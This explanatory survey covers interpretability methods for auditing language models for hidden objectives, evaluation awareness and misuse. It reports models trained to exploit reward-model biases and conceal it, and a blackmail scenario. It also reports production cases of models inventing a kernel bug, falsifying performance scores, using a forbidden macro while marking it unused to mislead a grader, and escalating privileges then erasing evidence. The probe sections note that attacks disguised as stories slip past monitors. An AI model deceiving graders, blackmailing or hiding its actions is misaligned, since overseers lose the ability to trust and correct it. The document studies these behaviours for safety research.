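In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a motive, instead of a single fact, in a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these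 biases and to conceal this.

An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model had stored the fact that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; noticing a habit, such as the use of chocolate, was not enough.

According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading hidden states. In a typical win, the agent asked for something, such as a recipe, that triggered an odd habit, and found a description that linked the habit to known biases of reward models.

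The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the fictional study, because a search for "reward model" found the study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse than these agents. They mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to start.

The wins without training data are less impressive because the researchers built the autoencoder from the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the fictional study. Some of the details it produced may have come from those weights. This matters less for an audit, which is meant to uncover what information the model contains, than for a claim about what a particular hidden state contains.

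The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to planted secrets is that they may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

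$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of texts. The average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a Patchscopes prompt turned the difference into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden states and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking.

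An agent with access to these readings and up to five questions for each pair of models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the readings, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the tuned model's states that lay along the difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the original model. The tuned model became worse at predicting its training texts and, in two of three cases, better at predicting unrelated text. A reading method that finds a planted secret may therefore be detecting this constant signal. Ordinary training may not produce it, since standard chat training left little or no detectable trace.

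Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data reduces the problem. When Minder and colleagues used equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. But the extra text can prevent a model from fully learning the planted facts, as it did most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in an earlier draft, where they trained the Taboo and user-gender models without unrelated data, which made the internal methods look unrealistically effective on Taboo. They then added ten times as many ordinary chat examples as secret ones. The oracle's 21% on Taboo also comes from models trained mostly on ordinary chats, so the objection applies less to that result.

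### Reading the difference between two models

An auditor who has the original model can use these differences deliberately. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the differences to autoencoders trained only on single hidden states. Subtracting one model's state from the other's removes much of what they share, so the autoencoder's description should focus on the effects of fine-tuning.

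The researchers tested 20 Taboo versions of each of four models and recovered most of the secret words. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the auditor didn't need a special prompt.

To check for lucky guesses, they also counted how often the descriptions mentioned the secret words of other Taboo models. Most words appeared mainly for the right model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for nearly every model, so a correct guess of "book" is weak evidence.

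Further training on differences, with a reward for naming the right word, helped the autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B much more than the one for Gemma 3 12B. On Taboo models withheld from this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Mentions of wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2% for Qwen.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared methods on three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent used each method's output to describe the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. Minder and colleagues' combination of Patchscopes and steering averaged 3.55, activation oracles 3.18 and natural language autoencoders 2.67. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoders often described the format of a text first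 and mentioned its topic only in passing, which misled the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues had tested the first two methods on similar models whose fine-tuning data was half ordinary chat, and both methods averaged a grade of about 2. This fits the objection that narrow training makes models easier to read. However, adding the chat data had also removed most of the models' broader misbehaviour, which a description had to identify to earn a high grade.

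### A planted suspicion of being tested

A Taboo model's secret is the same in every conversation, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested can vary between conversations. To check a reading of this suspicion, researchers need a label for each prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that provides this label. The researchers trained it on about 164,000 documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to leave the suspicion and the symbol out of its written reasoning.

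The symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, but in 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A statement that there was no evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states at earlier tokens. They tested 10 linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's output, and activation oracles. They built all of them on the original Qwen model, so none used information about what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each method.

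| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable, and these scores are probably too high because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results. On BBH, the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The oracle's training also seems to have added little, since an ordinary copy of the model reached a median of 0.580 when the researchers also chose its best version.

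A direction that predicted the symbol poorly could still control it. One difference-of-means direction for evaluation awareness had a median AUROC of 0.485. Adding it to the hidden states raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%.

The label may explain some of the low scores. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had recognised in writing as test questions, but not on prompts where the model had suspected that the user was testing its behaviour. A method that detected this suspicion would therefore have scored badly. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders.

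### Secrets that nobody planted

Success on a planted secret doesn't show how often a method would find one that arose in ordinary training. The Taboo and user-gender models were each given a single secret in one short round of training, and the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets from longer, more varied training may be spread more widely through a model's representations and so be harder to extract.

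Some models hide information that researchers didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have the information. Linear probes trained on unrelated data could detect the false answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked about as well, and came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. This is encouraging evidence that probes can transfer to dishonesty from ordinary training, but the facts are public and the researchers knew which topics to test.

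Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model could not report well, even though it had not learned to hide it. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings, the model was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its hidden states than when it read the text. The autoencoder may have made some of these inferences on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

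They also tested whether an autoencoder could explain a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. This showed whether the mark had influenced the model, without anyone planting a secret. A language model then predicted from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had influenced the answer. Its accuracy did not improve after the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training, or with better training methods. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden states may carry little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

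## Observation of production models

When a production model behaves oddly, researchers have no planted secret to check a reading against. They can only corroborate the reading by looking for other evidence that should exist if it is right, such as a flaw in the training data or a predicted change in behaviour after an intervention.

Developers increasingly rely on such readings because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models compute. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which Anthropic published on December 3, explains why the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks and now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude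 models did. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can reason without writing won't necessarily hide misconduct, but a transcript that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence that there was none.

Real incidents are the other reason to observe production models. Claude and other models have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted.

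### A Russian answer to an English prompt

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to investigate. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the descriptions of hidden states mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

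They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned different languages in five transcripts with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to the reply's language well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the autoencoder was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to keep assuming that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's first language from faint cues and answer in it. They searched the training data and found such examples.

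The faulty examples are strong corroboration because they exist whether or not the autoencoder's descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without these examples would test more strictly whether they caused the behaviour.

A second case from the same audit is less settled. The user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It might have planned to deceive the user or just preferred its own answer.

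The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Deception came up in the descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict without planning to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and this early answer contributed more to the model's response than the tool's output did.

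The graph supports the claim about the early calculation. The evidence against a plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on what the descriptions left out. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned its wrong answer. However, the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, which could explain the word.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

To find out whether an autoencoder can detect when a model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower the suspicion and checked whether the autoencoder's output changed accordingly. They chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a language model grade whether the description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers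 graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real traffic. The autoencoder flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise level and found flag rates above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

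The noise level is itself uncertain. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. The scoring rule also magnifies small error rates. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The low rate on Claude Code suggests such mistakes are much rarer there, but they may be more common on texts that look like tests. The researchers therefore also included real requests that resemble alignment tests, namely those flagged as harmful or as attempts to bypass safeguards. The rates on these were also low.

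For the second comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Both comparisons change the text, so text inversion could produce the same pattern. The third test avoids this by keeping the prompt the same. The researchers took the difference between hidden states for a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't, then added this direction to the model's states or subtracted it from them. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. But the verbalizer was reading states that contained the added direction, so this mainly shows that it can detect the direction.

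Together, the tests make it likely that the autoencoder detects something related to suspicion. They don't measure how often it misses suspicion, and one result suggests that the miss rate could be substantial. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of a test more often than the autoencoder detected any. Random sampling of tokens explains part of this gap, because the written remark was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Yet even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test.

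For the same reason, a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The rate is more useful for comparing evaluations or conditions.

### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

Suspicion matters most if it changes what the model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same blackmail scenario. The model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day.

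Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations, including "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the lens directions for these from the hidden states at every token in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this removal.

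| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The unaltered model therefore declined in every run partly because it recognized the test. But even the altered model declined in 93% of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real life. Removing 28 directions at every token may create hidden states that the model never normally produces, and a model that has lost the concept of "fake" may reason differently from one in a convincing situation. Removing an equally active set of unrelated words would help separate the effect of suspicion from general disruption.

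### Leads from other audits

The lens also offered an explanation for a strange response from Opus 4.5. Another model, acting as the auditor, had given it invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it).

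In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. These words could reflect an intention to deceive, or just the fact that the bug and the scores were fake.

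Autoencoders have produced similar leads for later models. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this line was described in the autoencoder's output as a way to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing cite a case in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence, which was described as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also found descriptions of reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one.

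In several of these cases, the misconduct was visible in the transcript. The readings add a possible motive, which is the hardest part to confirm, especially since autoencoders are known to confabulate. Readings are useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but are not a substitute for running it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several methods of reading hidden states, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

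These cases also provide little evidence of how much the methods miss. Auditors often start with a transcript that already looks suspicious, and autoencoders take so much compute that complete readings are limited to about 10,000 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised form of misconduct might not appear in the lens. Training can also make a model's hidden states less readable, so a method that works on one model may not work on the next.

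### Probes on live traffic

Researchers can estimate a miss rate when they have labelled examples, as they do for requests to help with cyberattacks. Probes are fast enough to check every request because the model has already computed the hidden states they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running on public versions of Gemini.

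Their main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose that ten harmful tokens each score 5 and the other 900,000 tokens each score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so a probe that averages over the prompt misses the attack. The researchers' preferred probe instead computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

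Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. The full probe combines ten such heads. The table compares it with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies each prompt from its text. The probes were not trained on long prompts.

| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Window probe | Attention probe | Averaged linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, false alarms | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
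| Harmless security questions, false alarms | 14.09% | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% |
| Long attacks, missed | 6.06% | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 13.51% | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 20.65% | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% |

The new design mostly solved the problem with length. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Neither approach solved disguised attacks, and the window probe missed more than two in five attacks rewritten as stories.

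When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, a probe with the window probe's error rates on short prompts would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. One remedy is to use the probe for clear cases and send the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainty was large. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

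In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe that also monitors the model's own actions. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from the work of AI agents. It reads the hidden states of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running it on one extra GPU reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

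The 93.1% applies to fairly clear cases, because a language model labelled the passages and left them unlabelled when its verdicts were inconsistent. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks adapted to Beam and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, though attackers who knew about the probe might do better.

Probes for misuse mostly detect content stated in the text, so their success is weak evidence that probes can detect an unspoken plan. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to detecting such a plan. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The company has built probes that detect this signal while the model works.

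### When a good ranking gives bad alarms

AUROC can be a poor guide to how a live monitor will perform. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92% of the harmless ones but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless cases catches no harmful ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a monitor of AI agents, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Gao cautions that the test fell just short of the 40 positive cases planned in advance.

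A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates changed the false-alarm rate of existing probes but barely affected their AUROC, so checking the AUROC missed most of the failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, and resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the rate back to its target.
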